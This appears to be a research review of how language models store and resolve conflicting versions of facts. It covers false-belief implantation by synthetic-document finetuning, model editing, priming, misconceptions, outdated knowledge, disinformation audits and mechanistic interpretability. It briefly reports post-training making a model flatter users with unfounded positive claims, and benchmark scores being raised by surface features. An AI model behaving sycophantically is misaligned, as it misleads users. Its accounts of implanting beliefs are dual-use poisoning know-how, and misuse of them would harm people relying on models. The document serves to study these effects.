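The tests of internal activity gave mixed results. A linear classifier trained to separate ordinary true and false statements usually rated the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model, then trained classifiers to look for anything that set the false claims apart. These classifiers missed all the claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier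 events, but they detected the rest. Detection does not prove that the model disbelieved a claim, because the classifiers may have picked up a trace of something else, such as the unusually many words for surprise in the generated documents.

### Repetition and variety in the new documents

Belief in a claim typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens, and belief in egregious claims kept increasing with more. This is far more text than the 77 short texts per question in *Layer of Truth*, but the two aren't directly comparable because Slocum and colleagues used a much larger model, mixed their documents with web pages and trained only a small set of added weights.

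The researchers also varied the number of distinct documents while keeping the amount of training fixed. For the more plausible claims, a small set that the model saw many times worked about as well as a large set that it saw once. For one egregious claim, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 reduced the rate of belief from 80% to 50%. Repetition was therefore enough when the model had little reason to reject a claim, but variety helped when the claim contradicted much of what the model already knew.

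With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, models trained on paraphrases of one description answered direct questions about the claim as well as models trained on many kinds of document. But the models trained on varied documents used the claim much more in indirect tasks. This is some of the best evidence that repeating a claim can change a model's answer to a question, while surrounding the claim with related material affects how widely the model applies that answer.

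Slocum and colleagues also started with poor documents and improved one feature at a time. Making the documents more consistent with the description of the false world helped substantially, as did stating the claim more directly. Making the documents more realistic helped much less. Crediting the claims to real, well-known institutions made no difference compared with invented institutions or none at all, which is some evidence against the account based on a source's record. However, no other source in those documents contradicted the claim, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a reliable source and an unreliable one disagree.

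Durable belief is harder to produce through a prompt than through finetuning. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on documents that match facts stated in its prompt, so that it learns to treat such facts as true. This produced stronger belief than prompting the original model, but the belief gave way more easily under repeated challenge than one produced by finetuning on 10,000 documents about a single claim.

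### Whether dependent facts change too

The documents in these experiments described many of a claim's consequences, so a model did not have to work all of them out. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, studied what happens when training changes one fact and leaves the consequences unstated. This is a case of what philosophers call *belief revision*, the problem of how a rational agent should adjust its beliefs when it learns something new.

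For most real facts, the correct adjustment is hard to determine. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from somewhere else. Hase and colleagues therefore built an artificial world in which they could calculate the correct adjustment. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata, a public database, and generated 204 million tokens of short sentences about them. The corpus covered about 100,000 true facts, along with some false alternatives that appeared less often. Some facts depended on others. For example, a person's school affected their likely occupation, and their birthplace affected their likely citizenship. A model with 83 million parameters, trained from scratch on this text, memorized more than 90% of the true facts.

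The researchers compared this model with an ideal Bayesian learner, which updates its probabilities by counting sentences. If n of the N sentences about a person's education name a particular school, and there are K possible schools, the probability of that school is

p(school) = (1 + n) / (K + N).

The learner then finds the probability of an occupation by averaging over the schools:

p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school).

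Suppose that 90% of one school's graduates are architects, compared with 10% of another's, and that a person attended one of the two. If new evidence lowers the probability that the person attended the first school from 0.95 to 0.05, the probability that they are an architect should fall from 0.86 to 0.14.

Hase and colleagues finetuned the language model on one changed fact at a time, and gave the ideal learner the same fact as if it had appeared in many sentences, often 1,000. The language model learned the changed fact almost every time, and its answers about other people barely changed. But when a dependent fact should also have changed, its agreement with the ideal learner on that fact fell from 97% to 1%, mostly because its answers stayed the same. Its average error on the dependent fact's probability rose from 0.34 to 0.59. In one example, changing a woman's university should have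 changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make that inference.

The standard is harsh, though. Its formula for a person's occupation uses only their school and ignores any sentences that state the occupation directly. That is correct in the artificial world, because the program that generated the sentences chose occupations based only on the school. In real life, an obituary that calls someone a film producer is good evidence of her occupation, whichever university she attended. Some of the model's apparent failures would be reasonable caution with ordinary text.

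The model's logical errors are harder to justify. After it learned the new sentence about the woman's university, what it learned did not carry over to the same sentence with "is true" added at the end. Hase and colleagues note that their model was too small for some basic logical skills and that a larger one might do better.

Weak evidence suggests that more repetition can help a model combine facts. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, had a model memorize who was the mother of whom among invented people, then taught it where the children had studied. They tested whether it could link each mother to her child's school, a pair that never appeared together in training. Accuracy was 14% after up to 15 passes through the facts about mothers, and 36% after 20. But on a multiple-choice version, accuracy was 16% after both 15 and 20 passes, so the improvement may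 not mean much. With both facts in the prompt, accuracy was 95%.

### Changes in unrelated answers

A new claim can affect facts that don't depend on it without affecting those that do. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, using 1,320 short texts, many of them false or absurd. Each text contained one of 12 keywords, such as a colour, a job or a food. In a separate run for each text, the researchers added it to 20 to 40 consecutive batches of a model's ordinary training, then tested the model on other prompts.

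After training on a text that linked joy with the colour vermilion, a model also gave vermilion as a colour for polluted water, sand and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this *priming*. They measure it by dividing the probability of the keyword (here, "vermilion") after training by its probability before, and averaging over prompts on the same theme. The effect was much weaker for prompts on other themes. A high ratio can still correspond to a small probability, but in practice the models did produce the keywords more often.

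The best predictor of priming was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in its original text before training. Keywords with a probability below about 0.001 tended to spread to other answers, while those above that level spread very little. The pattern held for models from the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families, and was already clear after three training exposures to a text, spaced 20 batches apart. The relationship was much weaker when the researchers put the text in the prompt instead of training on it.

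To test whether the keyword's low probability caused the priming, the researchers rewrote 48 of the texts that had produced the most priming. They added intermediate details before the surprising keyword, which made it more predictable without changing the main content. Priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the Gemma and Llama models, yet PaLM 2 still learned the original texts. Supporting context therefore seems to limit a surprising claim's effect on unrelated outputs, although the experiment did not test whether it makes the claim more believable.

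One possible explanation is that a model has to change more to learn an unlikely keyword. Sun and colleagues found only partial support for this, because priming rose along with memorization during training in PaLM 2 but not in the other two models. They also found that discarding the largest 8% of weight changes reduced priming in PaLM 2 by a median of 96% while leaving memorization largely intact. Memorization and priming therefore depend on partly different weight changes, but the mechanism is still unknown.

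Compared with the results from Hase and colleagues, this looks like the wrong kind of generalization. A new claim about a person's university should have changed a model's answer about her occupation but didn't, while a sentence about joy changed a model's answer about the colour of water. If both findings apply to ordinary training, a new claim affects answers on similar topics more easily than answers that logically depend on it.

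Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern at a small scale. They taught models invented facts about five relations, including authorship, capital cities and mothers. Afterwards, the models' performance changed on real facts about the same relations, but their knowledge of other relations survived. The invented facts didn't contradict the real ones, so a model can lose or alter knowledge without a direct conflict. The researchers also found that training a model on a second wording of a relation substantially changed its performance on the wording it had memorized first.

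This kind of overwriting is partial, and old and new material can coexist. After one model had memorized 100 mother-child pairs, Wu and colleagues finetuned it on false statements that half of the mothers were abusing their children. The model made the same accusation against the other half, but it still correctly identified who was whose mother. This shows that training can attach a new claim to stored facts without erasing them, but not how a model chooses between contradictory claims, since the accusations were compatible with the stored facts.

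### Repetition or related facts

Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model assigned to a false claim before training was a good predictor of how well they could implant it. This probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most of their measures, and was a better predictor than the model's own rating of the claim's plausibility. But a claim can have a low probability because the true version is repeated often, because related facts conflict with it, or both. Both reasons apply to the inverse cube law of gravity, since many textbooks state the inverse square law and the orbits of the planets fit the inverse square law.

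The less extreme claims make a better comparison. News reports directly contradict the claim that Johnson rejected LIV Golf, but little else that a model knows depends on his decision. The claim that Roman concrete absorbs methane is probably the reverse, since few pages explicitly deny it but a good deal of chemistry counts against it. The models readily accepted both kinds of claim when asked directly, but the stricter classifiers detected all the subtle claims and only two of the five about earlier events. Classifiers may therefore detect a claim more reliably when it conflicts with related facts than when other text directly contradicts it. This is tentative, since each group was small and the researchers did not sort the claims by how often the true version appeared in the training text.

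The results from Churina and colleagues suggest that repetition in pretraining does not strongly protect a fact from later change. Concrete facts that they describe as common shifted the most, while specialized or time-specific facts were more stable. If repetition gave strong protection, the common facts should have been the hardest to change. But the researchers did not count how often each fact appeared in pretraining, and a false answer such as "tiger" may be easier to learn than an obscure one.

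Of these studies, only Hase and colleagues' artificial world has the information needed to separate the effect of repetition from that of related facts, because its corpus records how often each version of a claim appears and which other facts bear on it. A researcher could choose facts that the model holds with equal confidence, some because of repetition and some because of related facts, and count the training steps needed to overturn each kind. Hase and colleagues instead made each change succeed and then examined its consequences, so their results do not show how hard the old answers were to change.

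A difference might also appear after training on the new claim stops. In the Negation Neglect study, belief in a false eruption of Vesuvius returned once the researchers removed the questions that had suppressed it. Similarly, if a model has connected the ferry and the designer to the bridge, further documents about them could move its answer from 1941 back towards 1931. If 1931 had depended only on past repetition, it would recover only if new documents stated it again.

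## Misconceptions and outdated facts in real training text

Researchers who implant a false fact decide how many documents state it and what else those documents contain. On the open web, both depend on what people repeat and how long old pages stay online. A false answer can become common there because many writers share a misconception, because the world changed after most of the pages appeared, or because someone published the same claim on many sites. Researchers can easily collect models' answers in such cases, but few have counted the competing versions in the training text.

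### Misconceptions and model size

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and superstition, that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. They call a model's false answer an *imitative falsehood* if it is likely in the kind of text the model trained on. By contrast, a model gets 1241 × 123 wrong because it hasn't learned multiplication well enough. Larger models fit their training text better, so they should make fewer multiplication mistakes but produce more imitative falsehoods.

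The models of the time mostly behaved this way. The largest GPT-3 model did best, answering 58% of the questions truthfully when given a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model said that a mirror is a piece of glass, while the largest said that you would have seven years of bad luck.

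Lin and colleagues counted replies such as "No comment" as truthful, so small models could score well by giving little information. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which compared the probabilities of fixed true and false answers. The researchers had written 437 of the questions by trying them on GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently got right, so the remaining questions might have exploited some quirk of wording. To check this, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models then did better. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference.

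These results are only indirect evidence for the frequency account, because Lin and colleagues assumed that the false answers were common in training text and did not count them. More pages may reject a well-known misconception than assert it. If Negation Neglect also occurs in pretraining, some of the pages that reject the misconception could still strengthen the model's belief in it.

Some misconceptions fit partly with other facts. The belief that carrots greatly improve night vision is partly supported by the fact that vitamin A deficiency can cause night blindness, whereas the belief that frogs are reptiles conflicts with most textbook facts about amphibians. The consistency account predicts that models should be less likely to reject the carrot myth, but an overall benchmark score would not show this difference because it combines both kinds of question.

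### Pretraining and later training

*New improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 post by the benchmark's developers, reported that scores now seemed to rise with model size, even among base models. The developers were unsure whether this also held when base models wrote their own answers. They also found that base models scored well below chat models of similar general ability, and attributed much of the difference to post-training (instruction tuning and reinforcement learning after pretraining).

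*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) gives scores for several model families before and after post-training. The table compares TruthfulQA with two tests of general knowledge, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects).

| Model family | TruthfulQA | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | 38% → 45% | 68% → 76% | 56% → 57% |
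| Llama-3.1 | 41% → 58% | 77% → 83% | 64% → 67% |
| Mistral | 39% → 54% | 73% → 78% | 58% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5 | 62% → 68% | 89% → 89% | 71% → 71% |

Post-training raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 6 to 17 percentage points and on MMLU by at most 3, so greater knowledge probably explains little of the improvement on misconceptions. However, the base and post-trained models received questions in different formats, which may account for some of the gains. In OLMo-2, accuracy rose slightly more on the science questions than on TruthfulQA.

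Pretraining also matters, since the Qwen2.5 base model scored higher than the finished Llama-3.1 model. The choice of post-training matters as well, since Tülu-3, a separately post-trained version of Llama-3.1, reached only 48%.

A model can score higher on TruthfulQA without having rejected a misconception. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The developers then released a version with one true and one false answer of similar length and form. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could still tell the answers in that version apart by features such as the number of negations and the amount of hedging. Post-training could therefore raise a model's score by changing its preference for such features, without changing which version of a fact it favours.

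Post-training can also make a model less truthful. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a Llama model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people rate highly. The share of replies that made an explicitly positive claim rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the truth was unknown, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the truth was negative. So better scores on misconceptions don't show that post-training favours the truth in general.

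Pretraining does not move models steadily towards or away from misconceptions either. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 3, a later model in the OLMo family. They gave each checkpoint correctly labelled examples of obviously true and obviously false statements, then asked it to label less obvious ones. Some sounded false but were true, such as "a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year", and others were common misconceptions. Accuracy repeatedly rose and fell between checkpoints, although results on standard benchmarks stayed stable.

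The checkpoints came from a part of training where the documents were in random order, so the expected share of each misconception did not change. Frequency in the whole corpus therefore does not easily explain the swings. Wen and colleagues suggest that simpler ways of answering compete with more general ones for the network's limited capacity, and that the documents in each stretch of training may determine which prevails. But the test measured how models label statements after a set of examples, so a checkpoint that labels a misconception as true might not produce it when asked an open question.

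### When the old answer was once correct

Unlike most misconceptions, outdated answers were once correct. This difference seems to affect how well models answer. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), which tested truthfulness in several languages, found that models handled questions about universal knowledge better than questions whose answers depend on time or context.

Suppose that a new survey lowers the official height of a mountain by 12 metres. Maps, guidebooks and lists of peaks have given the old figure for T years, and many of them stay online. If documents about the height appear at a constant rate, and a fraction s of those written after the survey still copy the old figure, the new figure becomes the more common one after

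T / (1 − 2s)

years. If T is 30, this takes 30 years when every new document is correct and 60 years when a quarter of them copy the old figure. If half or more do, it never happens. A corpus built from several crawls of the web can take longer still, because it may include the same old page more than once.

The old figure also fits more of the surrounding text. Earlier writers used it to calculate the climb from the nearest village, the height in feet and the mountain's rank among its neighbours. Unless someone corrects these numbers too, they still support the old height. Frequency and consistency then favour the same wrong answer, so a model that gives it is not evidence for either explanation over the other.

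### Effective knowledge cutoffs

Developers often report a knowledge cutoff, the date when they stopped gathering training text. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, compared this with a model's *effective cutoff* for a particular resource, the date of the version of that resource that best matches the model. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023. For each month, they measured the models' average perplexity on the start of each page. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a low value means the model predicts the text well. They took the month with the lowest perplexity as the effective cutoff.

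Pythia and two other model families trained on a corpus called the Pile had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy that the Pile includes three times. But RedPajama, an open model whose corpus included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, best predicted versions from around mid-2019.

The researchers searched RedPajama's training text to find out why. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents they found were versions from before 2023. Most of these came from general web crawls, which collect old copies of pages along with new ones. Duplicate-removal filters missed many of them, partly because two versions of an article can differ in small details such as citation numbers. Excluding Wikipedia's web address doesn't solve the problem. The RefinedWeb corpus did this but still contained Wikipedia articles copied to other sites.

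Comparing two versions of Pythia gives more direct evidence that repetition has an effect. One was trained on the Pile, which includes three copies of Wikipedia, and the other on the same corpus with duplicates removed. The second version had an earlier effective cutoff because the 2020 articles no longer had extra copies to outweigh the older ones from web crawls. Most of the content was the same, so a change in related facts is unlikely to explain the difference.

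However, perplexity measures how well a model predicts a whole passage, including sentences unrelated to any changed fact, so a model with an effective cutoff of 2019 may not name the officeholders of 2019. Cheng and colleagues showed that the most common version of a text can determine which version a model predicts best, but they did not test the model's answers to questions.

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, did test answers, using 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners, with the dates on which each position changed hands. Asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, a Llama-2 model with a cutoff of September 2022 named Tom Wolf instead of Josh Shapiro, which is unsurprising because Shapiro took office after the cutoff. But the model also named Toshiba as the owner of the computer company Dynabook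 in 2020, when the owner was Sharp. The cutoff cannot explain that mistake, because the correct answer had already changed to Sharp two years earlier. The model could have given the older answer because it was more common in the training text, but nobody can check this without that text. Elbadry and colleagues also found that a model's confidence does not distinguish outdated answers from invented ones.

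Documents that disagree about a changing fact may all have been correct when they were written. A model could avoid many outdated answers by learning which date goes with each version, but many pages don't state a date. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained separate networks on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024. For a question with a date, their system ignores any network whose training text extends past that date and combines the predictions of the others. This reduced errors based on later knowledge by up to 15%. It is less clear that this prevents outdated answers, because the system still uses networks from all the earlier periods.

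### Coordinated repetition and live search

Some organisations publish false claims on many websites at once, and several audits in 2025 examined whether chatbots repeat them. These audits focused on the Pravda network, about 150 websites that promote pro-Kremlin views. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network collects material from others, including Russian state media, and produces none of its own.

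NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published the most widely reported audit in March 2025. It tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, as The Decoder reported. The chatbots repeated the network's narratives in 33% of their replies, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that chatbots repeated disinformation much less often. Working from Manchester and Bern, they asked four chatbots 13 questions. Only 5% of the replies repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) quotes these figures alongside an informal check in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's false stories and linked to fact-checks.

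The audits used different chatbots and mostly different questions. They covered only 13 or 15 topics each, so the choice of questions could explain much of the disagreement. When Alyukov and colleagues used NewsGuard's question about whether Ukraine's president had banned the platform Truth Social, none of the replies referred to the network's sites. Chatbots or search results may also have changed between audits.

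Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references they did find mainly to *data voids*, which *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes as topics on which searches return few results from legitimate sources. A handful of pages with the false version can make up nearly all the text on such a topic, so the size of the network matters less than the lack of other pages.

Neither the 33% nor the 5% shows what the models had learned in training. Many chatbots search the web before answering and add the pages they find to the prompt, so they can repeat a claim that is absent from their weights. Commentary on the audits often overlooks the difference between training and retrieval. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* claims that the network's content enters the training data of major chatbots. Meduza's headline also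 refers to training data, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes has "retrieved data".

NewsGuard's examples ran up to February 2025, and it published its results in early March, so the newest stories had very likely not yet entered the training text of the chatbots it tested. A chatbot that repeated one of them had probably found it through search or accepted what the question assumed. Older stories could have come from either search or the model's weights.

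A clearer test would be to ask the same models the same questions with search turned off. It would work best with models whose developers publish their training text, because researchers could then count how often each claim appears. Repetition changed models' answers to easy questions in experiments by Churina and colleagues, but a pretraining corpus contains far more competing material. Duplicate filters should also remove some of the network's copied articles, although many old copies of Wikipedia pages survived such filters.

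### Counting versions in open corpora

Most developers keep their training text private, but the developers of Pythia, OLMo and Apertus have released theirs. Researchers can search these collections for particular claims or for documents that may have influenced an answer. For example, *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) traces OLMo models' stated confidence to examples in their pretraining and post-training text.

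Cheng and colleagues indexed nearly 4 trillion tokens and counted versions of Wikipedia pages in four steps:

1. They used the first 512 words of a page as a search query and kept the ten best matches in the corpus.
2. They compared each match with every monthly version of the page by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other.
3. They divided this number by the length of the match and kept only matches with a result below 0.2.
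4. They assigned each remaining match to the month of the closest version, and divided it equally among months that tied.

The method undercounts heavily copied articles because it is limited to ten matches per page. It also counts versions of a document separately, even when they give the same answer to the researcher's question. To count the conflicting heights given for a mountain, a researcher would instead search for its name, extract the heights mentioned near it, convert feet to metres and group the results. Someone would then have to read the sentences, because "surveyors once thought it was 12 metres higher" mentions the old height without asserting it. This is slow but feasible for a single question.

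Counting support from related facts is much harder because there is no fixed name or number to search for. A page may give the height of a cable-car station and the remaining climb to the summit without stating the summit's height, so a researcher has to add the numbers to find out which of the two heights it supports. Other facts only make one version more likely, as the ferry's closure does for the bridge's opening date, so the researcher also has to weight each one. A language model could do the classification, but its judgement of which version a fact supports would depend on its own training text.

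The number of possible connections is also very large. The graph that Zhang and colleagues used contains about 94 billion pairs of facts, and the facts in any pair might support or contradict each other. The graph is a small sample of what a web corpus contains. Checking every pair would still miss support that depends on three or more facts, such as the height of the station, the length of the climb and the date of the survey that measured them.

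## How rival versions are stored in the weights

Even an exact count of the versions in a corpus would not show how a trained network stores them. Suppose that a model always answers 1941 when asked about the bridge. Training on that year may have erased whatever the weights held about 1931 (*overwriting*). The weights may instead support both years, but 1941 more strongly (*coexistence*). Or they may link each year to a context, such as a source or a date, and a question that gives no context happens to retrieve 1941 (*context-bound storage*).

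The three possibilities differ in what would make the model answer 1931 again. After overwriting, the model would need new training on text that supports 1931. If the two years coexist, weakening the parts of the network that favour 1941 should be enough. With context-bound storage, a different prompt should be enough. A network could also combine these, for example by holding both years and using the source to choose between them.

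### People with two biographies

Researchers say a model has an *intra-memory conflict* when its weights store incompatible answers. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) created such conflicts in four models with about 1 to 4 billion parameters: GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B. They invented 2,000 people and wrote a short biography of each. For 1,000 of them, they added a second biography with a different university or employer. For example, Niels Cavalli studied at the University of Ukopnwm in his original biography and at the University of Ohfgrgr in the added one. Each invented name began with a different token, so the researchers could follow a version through the network by tracking one token.

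They continued pretraining each model on all 3,000 biographies to produce a conflicted model. They also trained a clean model from the same starting weights on only the 2,000 original biographies.

When prompted with the opening of a biography, for example up to the words "University of", the conflicted models gave the added version for about half of the 1,000 people. This split is consistent with frequency matching, since each version appeared in one biography. However, frequency matching would also make each person's two versions equally probable, and in GPT-2 XL their probabilities differed by 0.27 on average, a gap like that between 0.635 and 0.365. The original version was more probable for some people and the added version for others, so the differences almost cancelled out overall. The study doesn't explain why one version or the other was more probable for a given person.

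### Reading a prediction layer by layer

GPT-2 XL processes text in 48 layers. At each position, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to these numbers. A layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and an MLP block, which transforms the information at one position. After the last layer, a matrix W turns the list into a score for every token, and the network converts the scores into probabilities.

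The *logit lens* applies this final step early. If x_l is the residual stream after layer l, the lens calculates

p_l = softmax(W x_l),

where softmax is the conversion from scores to probabilities. The result approximates the prediction that the network would make if it stopped at that layer. It is less reliable for early layers, whose contents may not yet be in a form that W can read.

Pham and colleagues used the lens to compare the entropy of the two GPT-2 XL models' predictions. Entropy measures uncertainty, and is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability. It fell at the same rate in both models through the middle layers. From layer 40, it kept falling towards 0 in the clean model but rose towards 1 in the conflicted model. In bits, 1 is the entropy of an even split between two answers. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

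Pham and colleagues conclude that conflicts arise and are resolved in the final layers. However, the lens shows where a version begins to affect the prediction, which may not be where the network stores it. Earlier MLP blocks could hold both versions and pass them on. Other studies have linked these blocks to factual recall, but Pham and colleagues intervened only on attention.

### Replacing part of the network's activity

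To find out which layers affect the choice between versions, the researchers used *activation patching*. For Cavalli, it works as follows:

1. Choose a case in which the conflicted model gives the added version, Ohfgrgr.
2. Run the same model on a prompt about someone with only one biography, who studied at Ukopnwm, and save the output of an attention layer at the last token.
3. Run the prompt about Cavalli again, but replace that layer's output with the saved one.
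4. Check whether the answer changes from Ohfgrgr to Ukopnwm.

The steering rate is the share of cases in which the answer changes in this way. A drawback is that the saved activity comes from a prompt about a different person. *Cross-model patching* avoids this by taking the activity from the clean model, which processes the same prompt about Cavalli but has learned only his original biography.

The researchers also trained models on real facts and altered versions of them from the DynamicQA dataset. For these facts, they used only cross-model patching, because it is hard to find another real subject with the same answer and no conflict. The table gives the steering rate for the best single layer.

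| Model | Invented people, ordinary patching | Invented people, cross-model patching | Real facts, cross-model patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 23.5% | 21.4% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 72.6% | 61.9% | 42.5% |
| OPT-2.7B | 64.9% | 66.5% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.6% | 58.6% | 27.4% |

With cross-model patching, every model was harder to steer on real facts than on invented people. A likely reason is that the models had already seen many of the real facts in pretraining, an unknown number of times. GPT-2 XL's rates were low partly because it has 1,200 attention heads, compared with 512 in Llama-3.2-1B. It seems to spread the relevant computation over more heads, so replacing one layer has less effect.

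### Attention heads that favour one version

Pham and colleagues then picked out the 30 heads that contributed most to each version of an answer. They discarded heads that contributed strongly to both, leaving those specialised for one version. Questions about invented people had more specialised heads than questions about real facts, with an average of 13.4 against 10.6 per question in GPT-2 XL and 13.9 against 7.1 in OPT-2.7B, where the difference was largest. The abstract calls specialised heads "far more common" in synthetic conflicts, which somewhat overstates the difference in GPT-2 XL.

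Intervening on selected attention heads usually worked better than replacing a whole layer. Amplifying the 30 heads that contributed most to the original version restored it in 84% to 99% of cases for invented people and in 48% to 78% for real facts.

Switching off heads gives better evidence about storage than patching does. Patching inserts activity that already carries the original answer, so a change of answer doesn't show that the conflicted model still held it. Switching off a head inserts nothing. When the researchers switched off the heads specialised for the added version, the answer changed to the original version in 67% of cases in GPT-2 XL and in 82% to 99% in the other models. The biographies used 25 universities and 32 companies, so a model that had lost the original version would rarely have produced it by chance, and both versions must have been in the weights. For real facts,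 the answer changed to the original version in only 20% to 51% of cases.

The training made it easier for the two versions to coexist, though. Both biographies of each person were in the same text, which GPT-2 XL went through 40 times, so the model had many chances to relearn each version after training on the other.

Pham and colleagues also looked for a single circuit (a group of connected components) that handles every conflict. They selected the heads that were among the top contributors for at least half of the people and replaced only those heads' activity. The steering rate for invented people ranged from 5% in GPT-2 XL, where five heads qualified, to 52% in Qwen3-4B, where 24 did. For real facts, it was at most 29%. They suggest that separate circuits retrieve the two versions and that the stronger signal determines the answer. A more sensitive search could still find a shared circuit,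 as they acknowledge, and the 52% rate in Qwen3-4B is a reason to try one.

### Whether new training erases an old answer

Overwriting is more plausible when one version arrives after training on the other has stopped. *Can an Agent Rethink What It Knows?* (2026) tracked models learning new values for facts they already knew. After 8 training steps, the models still gave the old value in 174 of 192 answers under one training schedule and 166 of 192 under another. After 32 steps, they never gave it. The probabilities had started to move much earlier. Under the first schedule, the old answer was typically about 15,000 times as probable as the new one at the start, but only about 18 times after 8 steps. This fits the simpler explanation of the abrupt shifts that Churina and colleagues saw, which is that the scores change steadily.

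An updated model can stop giving an old answer on one test but still give it on another. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) measured how often an updated Qwen model still gave outdated answers to reworded questions. After an update that trained only a small set of added weights, the rate was 3.6% to 9.8%, depending on the set of facts. A method designed to resolve such conflicts reduced it to 0.03% to 2.2%.

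In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) recovered old answers from edited models without training the models on those answers again. They studied ROME and MEMIT, which change a fact by directly modifying the weights of one or a few layers. An edit might make a model complete "Marie Curie discovered" with krypton instead of radium. For each method and model, the researchers used a large set of different edits to train a single mask that selects edited weights to set to zero. On edits not used in that training, the models ranked the original answer above the new one in 68% to 82% of cases with the mask, compared with at most 7% without it. The mask set 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in the layer it acted on to zero.

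A mask that works on new facts can't have stored their original answers one by one, so most of that information must have survived elsewhere in the network. But the test facts shared ten types of relation with the training facts, so the mask may have learned something about which answers are common. Holmov and colleagues found that the edited weights send an unusually strong signal, which attention heads in later layers pick up, while the MLP blocks after the edit continue to process the original fact. These methods leave most of the network unchanged, so it is not very surprising that the original facts survive. Ordinary training can change every layer, so it has more ways to erase a fact.

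*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) provides evidence that ordinary training first suppresses old knowledge and later destroys it. The researchers trained a network on sequences from an artificial grammar, then finetuned it without some of the rules. The network quickly gave those rules little probability. If the researchers restored the rules soon afterward, it relearned many of them much faster than a network with random starting weights. After much longer finetuning, this advantage disappeared. A model's answers may therefore change well before the old version is gone from its weights.

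### New facts that hide old ones

Old facts can also become inaccessible when the new facts are about something else. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on 20 invented facts, one after another. When the training data for each fact was one statement in two formats, the final model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts. With 24 varied examples per fact, the figure was 46%.

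In 54 cases, a model failed every question about a fact it had been trained on as repeated statements. Even so, a sentence stating the fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained from training. More than two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact trained later. The later facts seem to have interfered with the answers without completely erasing the earlier facts. However, O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the models could give the lost answers again, and a sentence can remain probable even if the model never gives it as an answer.

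A separate experiment compared training on varied examples with training on repeated statements, both for an early fact and for the ten facts after it. Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the early fact by about 38 percentage points, but using them for the early fact itself made no clear difference. How firmly a model keeps a version may therefore depend less on how it learned that version than on the training that follows. However, training on repeated statements also changed the weights more, which could itself cause more forgetting.

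A possible mechanism comes from Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a network on two groups of invented people, with each group's attributes drawn from a separate set of answers, then finetuned it on new people whose answers all came from one of these sets. Recall of the group whose answers came from the other set collapsed, partly recovered as finetuning continued, and then slowly declined. The finetuning data didn't include the old facts, so the recovery must have used information that had survived in the weights.

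To explain this, the researchers built a simple model of memory in which every fact has a key, a list of numbers that represents its subject:

k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i.

The part μ is the same for every fact, e_i is specific to fact i, and α sets how much the keys have in common. Training on a new fact b changes the network's internal state for an old fact a in proportion to the dot product k_b · k_a. For two different subjects, the specific parts are almost at right angles, so the product is close to α. The internal states for all the old facts therefore move in nearly the same direction, towards the new answers. This hides the old answers but preserves most of the differences between them. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shared shift makes its predictions worse, so training partly reverses it. Smaller changes specific to each fact keep building up and cause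 the slow decline.

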